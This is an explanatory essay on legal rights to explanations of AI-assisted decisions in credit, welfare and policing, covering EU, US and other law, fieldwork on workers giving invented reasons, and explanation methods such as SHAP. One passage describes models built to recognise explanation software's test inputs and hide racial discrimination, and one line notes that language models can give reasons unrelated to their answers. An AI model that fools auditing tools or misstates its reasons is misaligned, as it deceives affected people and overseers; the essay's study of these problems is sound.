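The GDPR's right applies only to solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people take with the help of AI. *Article 86*, in the official text published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation using an AI system takes a decision "on the basis of the output", the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be one of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits.

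The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. In a yellow-light case, the bank would have to say that a program had flagged the application, that a risk analyst had then decided, and what the main grounds were. The article does not expressly require the deployer to explain how the program works internally. Its requirements are closer than the GDPR's to what frontline staff may be able to explain, because staff can often see the system's role.

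It is unclear how much a decision must depend on an AI system's output for the right to an explanation under Article 86 to apply. BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, says in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the right covers decisions based "mainly" on the output, but Article 86 does not contain that word. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one, and BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever an explanation is available under the GDPR. A borrower might then have to ask the credit bureau about her score under one law and the bank about its decision under the other.

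Article 86 has no practical effect yet. It applies from the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed to 2 December 2027 the sections that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and regulate them. Until then, no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

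The European Commission acknowledged in slides presented to national delegations, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that Article 86 might already apply during a postponement but would have no practical effect. The slides concerned an earlier draft with a more flexible timetable, but the reasoning holds for the final law. So Article 86 is formally in force today but gives nothing to a customer who invokes it.

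If a system was on the market before the December 2027 date, the amended Act applies to its operators only once someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but banks have no such deadline. On this wording, a bank that keeps running an unchanged lending program might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for it. Banks do update their software, so much depends on which updates regulators will accept as significant changes.

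### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer was involved. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

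Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see their connection to creditworthiness.

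The commentary also covers decisions made in stages by a program and a person. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scoring. If the applicant passed the scoring and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score put her in a grey band and an employee refused her after further review, the reasons must come from both. This last case is the German yellow light, and under Regulation B the answer is clear and does not depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated.

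The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said lenders can't withhold their reasons on the grounds that a model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if it wasn't the real one. Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw, as it did with dozens of other documents in May 2025. Lenders would still have to give accurate and specific reasons, because the statute, the regulation and the commentary require them.

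American law also divides responsibility between lender and credit bureau differently from the CJEU. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau and tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. This is nearly the position Schufa argued for, but in the United States the applicant can still get the reasons, because Regulation B requires the lender to explain.

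Under Regulation B, a lender may give its reasons orally if it tells the applicant that she can have them confirmed in writing. Employees can do this properly only if the lender has given them the reasons. The loan officer whose screen showed "no" or "refer with caution" did not have them, but he could still have told his friend that the bank must give specific reasons and whom to ask for them.

State laws add only limited requirements. Since July 2025, Minnesota has let people question a significant decision based on profiling, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, hear what they could have done to get a different result, but the law largely exempts banks. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, but not to explain those decisions. California's rules on automated decisions require businesses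 to explain how they used a system's output, but only from January 2027. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

### Britain, Canada and France

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, relaxing the general restriction on automated decisions but keeping safeguards for the people affected. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. France's code on relations between the public and the administration, as amended, covers decisions by public authorities.

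| Country | When the duty arises | What the person can learn | What a worker can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | An organisation takes a significant decision about her without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and how to comment, contest it or bring in a human | Whether anyone reviewed the case, if the worker knows, and how to ask for a review |
| Canada | A federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision | The system's role, the data and criteria, its output, and the main factors in the decision | The department's explanation, which for higher-impact systems must come with a refusal |
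| France | A public authority bases an individual decision wholly or partly on an algorithm | A notice that it did so; on request, the data, the settings and weights applied to her case, and how much the algorithm contributed | What the notice means, and how to ask for the details |

Canada's list covers most of what a person might want to know, but it is an internal government policy, not a statute, and does not bind banks. The French rule is the only one of the three that expressly entitles people to the weights, which CK could not obtain directly from a private company in Austria.

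### When a person signs

In European data protection law, Article 22 still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee must click to confirm each refusal, a bank can argue that a human decided and that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this argument, and their guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. California's more specific rules require that person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

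By these tests, front-desk staff who must refuse anyone the system flags red are not deciding anything. The recruiter who must justify herself to her team whenever she departs from the software's ranking is a harder case. She has the authority and probably the competence to overrule it, but she may seldom use either. An outsider could not tell from her signature whether she had considered the application or simply accepted the ranking.

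The *Schufa* ruling covers part of this problem, because a score can count as the decision even if someone at the bank formally makes another one. But the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. If a bank builds its own model and an employee signs off the result, the customer still has to show that the employee's involvement was only a formality. Article 86 would make this less important because it also covers assisted decisions, but it has no practical effect yet. The duties in Regulation B, the Canadian directive and the French code apply whether or not a person played a real part in the decision.

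For this reason, telling a customer "a colleague looked at your application" when nobody did may lead her to think that she has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. An adviser who knows that nobody reviewed a red-light refusal can say so, which would help the customer more than most explanations of scoring.

### Asking, and whom to ask

Many of these rights only help people who use them. Organisations provide privacy notices without being asked, but the notices are general. Under the GDPR, people get an explanation of a particular result only if they request it, and someone who does not suspect that a program was involved is unlikely to do so. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027.

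BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they think no explanation is due. So far, companies have received more advice on responding to requests. For example, a manual that the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social ministry has a section on answering Article 86 requests.

People often ask whoever is in front of them, and some regulators take account of this. The UK's data protection regulator advises that a person can request her data orally and from any part of an organisation, so a question at the counter may start the legal deadline for responding. The adviser doesn't have to know the answer, but she needs to recognise the request and pass it on. If she improvises an answer, the customer may go home satisfied and the request may never reach the people who know the answer.

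EU law does little to ensure that advisers are prepared to explain these decisions. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026, under the amended article, they have only had to take measures to support it and need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A bank can therefore meet this obligation even if its advisers cannot explain the program they use every day.

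## Why workers give reasons that are not the real ones

Advisers who cannot explain a lending program still face customers who ask why they were refused. Some advisers say only that the program refused the loan. Others give a reason of their own, which they may know they made up or may believe.

### Bankers, seed sorters and recruiters

In *Let Me Explain*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) describe how this happens. In separate fieldwork, each found that managers had given a decision to AI and that the experts who used to make it now had to explain the results to someone else. Mayer followed loan advisers at a large German bank between 2019 and 2025, observing for about 31 days and interviewing or talking with 55 advisers and 15 customers. Karačić observed seed sorters at a plant-breeding company for about 170 days, and van den Broek observed recruiters at a consumer goods firm for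 about 180. In all three places, the experts could not easily overrule the AI, and its decisions often made little sense to them.

In 2017 the bank handed its loan decisions to a machine-learning program. Advisers entered the customer's details and received a decision. If the program refused the loan, it also listed reasons, which management intended to help advisers explain the refusal. Many advisers kept this list to themselves, for instance by not turning the screen towards the customer, and explained the refusal in their own terms. Mayer and colleagues call this "masking".

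The page often puzzled the advisers. One recalled a customer with an above-average income and no debts, whose page gave "unstable financial situation" as the reason. In such cases advisers gave customers common grounds for refusal instead, such as a bad credit history or a new income threshold. One found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency markets for new thresholds, and added, "How should the customer know?" This adviser was knowingly misleading customers. Showing them the page would have given them the best evidence the adviser had, though its reasons only approximated how the program had decided.

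Mayer watched one adviser tell a customer that a problem in his credit history had led to the refusal. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts and could not think what the problem might be. The adviser insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, saying "Mhm, okay, weird." Other customers also deferred to the adviser's expertise, or said they might try another bank.

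The seed sorters used to judge seeds by hand and eye. After the company bought machines that scan each seed and sort it immediately, the sorters' job was to load the machines and explain the results to the supply chain managers, who decide where each batch goes. When a manager asked why the machine had rejected part of a batch, a sorter would look for a visible defect in the seeds and name it, without knowing whether the machine had used it. One sorter explained that you say something about colour or size, "even if that was not the reason from the model".

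Recruiters did the opposite. Senior managers had long doubted their judgement, so when an AI tool began choosing candidates for interview in 2018, recruiters welcomed its scores as objective evidence and put them on their slides. They no longer saw CVs or motivation letters. One recruiter did not know whether the personality traits in a candidate's word cloud were her strongest or her weakest. The recruiters were at least showing the tool's real output, but they could not explain what it meant. When a manager asked whether a score of 59 was good, he was told it was low, and complained that he could not see why without a reference point.

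### Why the sorters improved and the bankers did not

The supply chain managers needed a better answer than "colour" because they had to decide which country a batch should go to. They phoned the sorters and complained in meetings. The sorters, who dealt with the same managers every week, began to study the machine's images and noticed features that seemed to be linked to late or uneven growth. They ran small research projects comparing the images with how the seed grew in the field. "Before I would just say it's color, but now I can show them," one said.

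The bankers were under no such pressure. A customer might apply for a loan only once in several years and assume that the adviser knew best. Customers who doubted the answer might go to a competitor without complaining, so the adviser never heard that the explanation had failed. By 2025 a manager at the bank worried that customers would see no point in having a personal adviser, but the advisers were still masking.

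Recruiters also met the same managers repeatedly and responded to their complaints. The recruiters and developers spent four months designing a report that compared each candidate with the firm's high and low performers and suggested interview questions. Managers liked and used it. One recruiter's dream was to "let the tool speak for itself", and recruiters presented the report as the tool's own neutral output, although they had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions of the scores.

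Mayer and colleagues attribute these differences to whether clients value the expert's knowledge and whether the expert meets them often enough to learn what they need. This is plausible, but other differences could have mattered as much. Sorters could see the seeds and images and find out how a batch had grown, whereas a bank adviser never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid.

The researchers also judge an explanation mainly by whether clients understood and accepted it, which is little evidence that it was true. The sorters' research could show that a feature in an image went with poor growth, but not that the machine had rejected a seed because of that feature. A sorter might therefore be right that a batch would come up late but wrong about why the machine had rejected it. Such mistakes could hurt buyers, because managers used the sorters' explanations to refuse refunds.

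Of the people who received explanations, only the bank's clients were themselves affected by the decision. The recruiters explained their choices to managers, and the research did not include the rejected applicants. The bank is therefore the case most like a benefits office or a call centre, and explanations there did not improve. A caseworker who sees the same claimant every month may get more feedback than a banker does, but a claimant is less able than a supply chain manager to demand a better answer.

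### What the advisers were protecting

Loan advisers were afraid of becoming unnecessary, since a customer may as well apply online if the program decides. One adviser felt that telling customers that the program decides amounted to "rationalizing myself out of the equation". Sorters also had a more everyday motive, embarrassment. One said you feel a bit stupid if someone asks how the model decided and you don't know. Some also wanted to be useful, and a manager can act on "colour" but not on "the model decided". Workers can therefore invent reasons without meaning any harm.

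Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 53 employees and managers at what appears to be the same bank, and 11 people at the software company. Newcomers to loan advising, many of whom had moved from the service desk, had no lending expertise to defend. They followed the program's guidelines and often showed customers the rejection itself. One was glad not to have to get involved in the discussion. Experienced advisers felt reduced to data entry, and claimed that they could explain a refusal better than the newcomers could. But neither group could see how the program decided, because the software company did not share its decision rules with the bank's staff.

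Some experienced advisers discovered one of the program's actual grounds for refusal by cheating. The program refused people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it did not necessarily check the date. One adviser described changing one year to two and getting an approval. This was falsification, and the software company looked for such patterns, but it taught the adviser more reliably than years of lending experience could why the program refused some people. The adviser still knew the rule only roughly, describing the limit as less than a year, while Strich and colleagues give it as six months. A bank could let advisers test such changes openly, without saving them to the application, which is close to what the American loan officer wanted.

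### How police analysts came to replace a forecast

The German advisers presented a program's decision as one they understood. At a Dutch police station, analysts ended up presenting their own judgement when police managers expected a program's. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes the police case, based on 31 months of fieldwork. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives an earlier, more detailed account, based on 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews.

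The police had a program that used 47 variables about residents and past crimes to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. Police managers did not look at its maps. They relied on a small group of back-office staff called intelligence officers, whose job had been to look up information in police databases for colleagues.

At first the intelligence officers only passed the predictions on, clicking through the map 168 times a week and typing out every prediction without reasons. Police managers found the lists too long to use. The program's developers wanted the officers to "enrich" the predictions with likely causes, which the program did not provide. One developer suggested that if an area had drug problems, the officers might say that addicts were behind the burglaries.

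The officers then began interpreting the predictions. They asked the developers what each prediction was based on and received a list of all the variables, which did not show which ones had affected it. So they looked for explanations in police records. They cut the predictions from about 28 time slots to five and deleted those that made no sense to them. They added details to the rest, such as outdated locks, a nearby centre for former convicts, or the names of possible suspects. One officer described the result as telling managers, "It is like this for these reasons."

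These details may have been accurate and useful, but nobody knew whether they had anything to do with the prediction. One officer explained that if the program had flagged an area because of past burglaries, the police could send patrols, but if it had done so because residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them to protect their homes. An invented reason could therefore lead to the wrong response even if the prediction was right.

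Police managers were pleased and invited the officers to regular management meetings. Burglaries in the area fell by 47 percent in a year. The managers attributed this largely to the program, but Waardenburg points out that burglars may have moved to other kinds of crime.

In the end the officers became what Waardenburg calls curators. They had come to trust their own searches more than the program, and they asked the local IT desk for a simple spreadsheet-based tool they could understand. They decided for themselves what the problem was and sometimes checked afterwards whether the program's results matched. They put their advice on a single slide without a source. The head of their department thought they should keep these choices from police managers, who only needed a clear recommendation. One police manager still credited the program with giving direction to police work.

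The officers may well have given better advice than the program. But a patrol officer who told a resident that the algorithm had picked out her street could have been wrong, with no way of knowing it. The officer would have been repeating in good faith what managers believed, and the managers believed it because no one had told them about the change.

### Mistakes people make about their own reasons

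People can also be wrong about why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, almost all denied it.

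In another experiment, people memorised word pairs and then named a product or an object from a given category. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across the categories, such hints raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from about 10 to about 20 percent. People gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

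Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they did something usually apply a common-sense theory of what normally causes such behaviour, rather than looking inward and finding the cause. If the theory fits, they are right, but an outsider could have given the same answer. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 with 128 students, who assessed a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had not seen the application. Those accounts had little to do with what had actually influenced the students, except when they judged her intelligence.

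This could explain some of what the loan advisers said. An experienced adviser has a good theory of why banks refuse people, built up over years when people made the decisions. Mayer and colleagues note that the old criteria no longer reflected how the program decided. So an adviser who tells a customer "you have too much debt" may be sincere but out of date.

In a 2005 paper, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will justify choices they never made. In their experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps, even counting suspicions they voiced only afterwards. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face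 had, such as earrings. The researchers call this "choice blindness".

In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate statements on a form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When people read the form back, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

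Critics have raised good objections to both lines of research. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that participants in experiments like Nisbett's typically see only one version of the situation. They cannot know what they would have done in the other, so they can hardly be expected to report the difference. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered. If they inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred a later pair whenever it seemed no worse, then they chose by comparing quality, and position affected only the order of the comparisons. Herbert Simon and Anders Ericsson argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are thinking at the time, and go wrong mainly when they reconstruct it later.

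The photograph experiments involve low stakes, and participants may not want to accuse an experimenter of a trick. Memory also improves with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen, and those participants noticed the swap in 80 percent of cases.

These experiments suggest that a caseworker will explain her reasons more accurately if she notes what she is weighing while she reads the file than if a claimant asks her "why?" three weeks later. They do not show that nobody knows their own reasons. They also show that a mistaken answer can convince both the person giving it and the person hearing it. Language models asked to justify an answer can also give reasons that had no part in producing it.

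### Whether a worker can tell how far a score moved her

If people overlook the effect of position on a table, they may also overlook the effect of a risk score on a screen. Most evidence on this comes from interviews, in which workers describe their decisions afterwards. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence, transcribed recordings of 41 meetings in which child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The meetings covered 207 reports. For some of these, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. Workers were supposed to discuss the report before looking at the score.

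Workers usually kept to what they had already decided. They welcomed a score that agreed with them and dismissed a middling one as uninformative. When a score disagreed, they looked for faults in the program instead of reconsidering the case. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one worker said. The researchers found only two decisions that a score had changed, and no statistically significant association between scores and decisions.

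The workers also explained the scores to one another, often by guessing. They had three hours of training but were told little about how the program worked. One thought a score was probably low because the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge, and others expected high scores for parents with a criminal history. The program did not use parents' criminal records. If a worker had told a mother that her partner's conviction explained the score, the explanation would have been false, even though it sounded reasonable.

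The recordings support the workers' view that they mostly made up their own minds. But the recordings cover one county soon after the program arrived, and workers knew that researchers were watching. And 207 reports are too few to rule out a small influence. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger randomised trial of the same program, in which workers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to send high-risk cases for investigation. A shift like that shows up only across many cases, so no individual worker would be able to notice it.

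Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, looked for such shifts in another county in the western United States. Because of a technical fault, a similar score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to act on low-risk reports. It had no such effect on high-risk reports, and the effect on low-risk ones faded over time. The records suggested that staff were consulting the program more, although conversations with them might have given the impression that they were using it less and less.

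The paper suggests that the effect may have faded because teams looked at the score and ignored it, or because they had absorbed its lessons and no longer needed it. In the second case, a worker could truthfully say that she had not looked at the score, even though she was still deciding much as she had learned to from it.

These results are weaker than they look from the number of records. The county's timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers could not properly separate morning from afternoon meetings before the program arrived. After it arrived, morning teams acted on 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams on 37 percent, but it is hard to know how much of that gap already existed. Vaithianathan also belongs to the university centre that helped develop the Douglas County program.

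Laboratory experiments can measure influence more directly. A common method is to ask someone for an estimate, show them advice and then ask for a final estimate. The "weight of advice" is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

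Suppose a worker scores a family's risk at 40 out of 100, the program scores it at 80, and she settles on 60. She moved 20 of the 40 points toward the program's score, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If she says that she barely considered the program, her account is inconsistent with that figure. Weight of advice can be calculated only if she commits to a score before she sees the program's.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot compared how much people felt influenced by algorithms with how much they actually were in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Participants estimated what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right, and saw estimates from different algorithms. They said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though the biased one had made their own estimates worse by about as much as the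 accurate one had made them better.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect when they had 2,582 people write about social issues, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The opinions of those who used it moved towards that side, but most did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. When officials let a language model draft their reasons, the draft may likewise change what they think as well as what they write.

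None of the participants in these two studies had to answer for a child's safety. Estimating dots also resembles casework much less than a twelve-minute discussion among colleagues who see the score last does. Caseworkers may not be equally suggestible, but the experiments show that people's sense of not having been influenced is poor evidence that they weren't.

### "I made my own decision"

A caseworker who tells a parent "I made my own decision" may mean that she had the authority to go against the score. She is in a good position to know that, at least if she has done so before without getting into trouble. But workers can be unsure of this authority. One of the Douglas County teams worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score.

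The caseworker may also mean that she read the file and thought about it, which she will usually know. But the parent is likely to hear a stronger claim, that the decision would have been the same without the program. The caseworker can rarely know this from memory. She has better grounds for saying it if she recorded her decision before she opened the score and did not change it afterwards. That is still not proof, since she may have guessed the score in advance, as the Douglas County workers often did, or learned over the years to judge cases as the program does. If she saw the score first, she can truthfully say that she saw it and made the final decision, but not that it played no part.

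One of the two changed decisions in Douglas County shows how a decision can have both a true reason and an unnoticed influence. The team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse. After they saw a score of 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider the child's lacerations, which might or might not have come from scratching, and the team changed its decision. If the parents had asked why, "because of the lacerations" would have been true, since the team had weighed them. But the lacerations had been in the report all along, and the team looked at them again because of the score.

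## What explanation software can truthfully supply

The Douglas County workers could see a score but not how the program had reached it, so they guessed. Explanation software can reduce this guessing. Depending on the system, it may provide a printed rule, a list of reason codes, factor scores, a counterfactual explanation or a few paragraphs from a language model. Most of these can be accurate, but each only about something fairly narrow, and two accurate explanations of the same refusal can name different main reasons.

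### A refusal anyone can check by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income in thousands} - 30 \times \text{missed payments} - 0.5 \times \text{percentage of credit used}$$

Anyone who scores 0 or more passes. One applicant earns 30,000 a year, has missed one payment and uses 80 percent of the credit available to her. She scores 60 − 30 − 40 = −10, so the program rejects her application.

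If the lender prints the formula and her figures, the adviser can give her a complete and exact explanation. She can redo the sum, which the Houston teachers could not do with their scores. She can also see how an error in her figures would change the result. If she really uses only 50 percent of her credit, her correct score is 5 and she should have passed.

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a paper on credit scoring, calls programs of this kind "white box" models. Short decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, are another example. The paper points out that simple models often predict less well because they miss patterns that involve many factors at once. They can then give similar scores to people with very different risks, which especially hurts borrowers with little credit history. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in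 2019 that this loss of accuracy is often small or absent, and that nobody should make high-stakes decisions with models that need separate software to explain them. The adviser can only explain the kind of model her bank chose.

Even with the printed formula, an applicant can't see why a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points. And if an analyst made the final decision, the formula covers only the program's part in it.

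### Factor scores and the comparison behind them

Many lending models combine too many interacting factors for a printed formula to help anyone. Explanation software feeds altered versions of an application into the model, then records and summarises the outputs, without examining the model's inner workings. Bauer and colleagues stress that the results are approximations from a separate tool. The best-known method, SHAP, scores each factor. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee developed it in 2017 from a 1953 proposal by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

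The software needs a reference case, such as the average applicant. It begins with the reference values and replaces them with the applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how far the output moves at each step. The effect of a replacement can depend on which ones came before it, so the method considers every possible order. A factor's score is its average effect over all the orders. In symbols, the score of factor $i$ is

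$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, and $S$ is a set of factors that already have the applicant's values. $v(S)$ is the model's output with those values in place, and the square bracket is the change in output when factor $i$ is added. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. The scores always add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference output.

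In the lender's formula the order makes no difference, because the three terms are simply added together. The reference case makes a great deal of difference:

| | This applicant | Average applicant | Points gained or lost | Applicants who just passed (average) | Points gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 45 | −30 | 32 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −15 | 0.3 | −21 |
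| Credit used (%) | 80 | 40 | −20 | 86 | +3 |
| Score | −10 | 55 | −65 | 12 | −22 |

When she is compared with the average applicant, income is the main reason for the refusal. When she is compared with applicants who just passed, the main reason is the missed payment, and her credit use counts slightly in her favour. Both comparisons are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the second explains why she fell short of people who barely passed. An adviser who tells her "it was mainly your income" leaves out the comparison with the average applicant, which the statement depends on.

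The averaging over orders matters when factors interact. Suppose the program also deducts 12 points from anyone who has missed at least one payment and uses more than 75 percent of their credit. The applicant now scores −22. The software attributes the extra 12 points to whichever of the two factors it changes second. Averaged over all orders, each factor gets half of the 12 points, or 6, so compared with the average applicant, she now loses 21 points for the missed payment and 26 for credit use. This split is a reasonable convention for sharing out a joint effect, but no line of the program deducts 6 points, so the worker can't describe it as what the program did.

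With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so software often estimates the scores from a sample of them. A factor's score describes what its present value contributed to the result, given everything else in the application. Bauer and colleagues warn anyone using the scores to give advice that a positive score does not mean that increasing the factor would increase the result.

### Reason codes under Regulation B

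Reason codes are short standard phrases, such as "length of residence", that a lender gives as its reasons for refusing an applicant. A scoring program can select them by ranking the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each, which again requires a comparison.

American law largely leaves the choice of comparison to the lender. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary to Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

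Two lenders using the formula above could therefore send the same applicant different lists and both comply. One would list her missed payments and then her income, and the other her income, credit use and missed payments. The difference in order may not matter much to her, but the first list leaves out credit use because people who narrowly passed used even more of their credit than she does. She would not learn from it that reducing her credit use to 60 percent would have been enough to pass.

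The codes can also be very terse. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes a passage from the 1976 legislative history that describes consumers benefiting from more detailed reasons, such as their "short residence in the area". An adviser can usually supply the missing word, but if she is unsure which way a factor counted, she should ask.

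American customers who are refused credit may receive two lists that look alike. One gives the lender's principal reasons, and the other gives the key factors that lowered the credit score the lender used, which often comes from a credit bureau. Under the commentary, the second list does not meet the duty to give specific reasons. An adviser who reads from it is explaining the credit score, which may have been only one input to the refusal.

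Automatic refusals are the easiest to explain. If a bankruptcy alone rules an applicant out, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy, and the adviser can tell the customer it was the reason.

### What would have passed

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference case. The applicant would have scored exactly 0 and passed with either an income of 35,000 or credit use of 60 percent. She would have passed with 20 points to spare if she had never missed a payment, though she can't change that now. The lender can test each statement by running the altered application through the program, which makes these statements easier to verify than factor scores. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

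The difficulty is choosing which alternatives to show. Bauer and colleagues describe DiCE, a widely used program that generates several alternatives. Each must produce the desired result and stay close to the real application, and they should differ from one another. Somebody has to define "close", and there is no neutral way to decide whether earning 5,000 more is a smaller change than using 20 percentage points less of one's available credit, especially since many people can make only one of these changes.

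A counterfactual also doesn't give the reason for a refusal. The applicant would have passed with an income of 35,000, but she would have passed with lower credit use too. The adviser can't promise that her next application will succeed, because the statement holds for the program as it stood that day, with everything else unchanged. If she raises her income by changing jobs, a more complicated program might count the new job against her, and the lender might raise the pass mark in the meantime.

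In 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth, in Germany, ordered a credit bureau to disclose how it had weighted each item of data and what the score would have been without that item. Bauer and colleagues read this as requiring the bureau to calculate the exact effect of each item. But "without" could mean several things. If the lender's formula treats a missing figure as zero, the applicant scores 20 without her missed payment and 30 without her credit use, which makes credit use the main reason. If it uses the average applicant's figure instead, income is the main reason again. Between them, the methods have made each of the three factors the main reason for the same refusal, with correct arithmetic every time.

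### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Researchers had found both problems in real software well before 2025. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most to the same prediction. Many of the data scientists they asked dealt with this by using rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they liked best.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could deliberately make explanation software give false explanations. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on artificial applications, which often combine values that no real person has. Using data about credit and crime, Slack's team built programs that could recognise these artificial cases. The programs discriminated by race when they processed real people but applied a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the explanations could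 present the harmless factor as the one that mattered. A bank adviser who read out such an explanation would have no way of knowing it was false.

Bauer and colleagues point out that a lender can hide discrimination through its choice of reference data. Suppose a program deducts 10 points from every woman. If half the people in the reference group are women, a woman's factor score for sex is −5. If all of them are women, it is 0, and the software correctly reports that her sex did not lower her score compared with other women. A lender could also show only the counterfactuals that put the responsibility on the applicant, such as a higher income, and leave out one that would reveal an unlawful ground. Bauer and colleagues warn that lenders could do these things, but they don't accuse any lender of doing them. A customer cannot tell a faithful explanation from a selective one, and in most cases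 neither can the adviser.

Data protection law may complicate such explanations, because the reference data are often the past applications on which the lender trained its model, and the GDPR restricts using personal data for new purposes. Bauer and colleagues worry that a lender could break the law by using those records to explain a decision. They note that the Bayreuth court and the CJEU ordered explanations without raising the problem, which suggests that the courts see explaining as part of the original purpose.

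### Whether a language model's reasons match its answer

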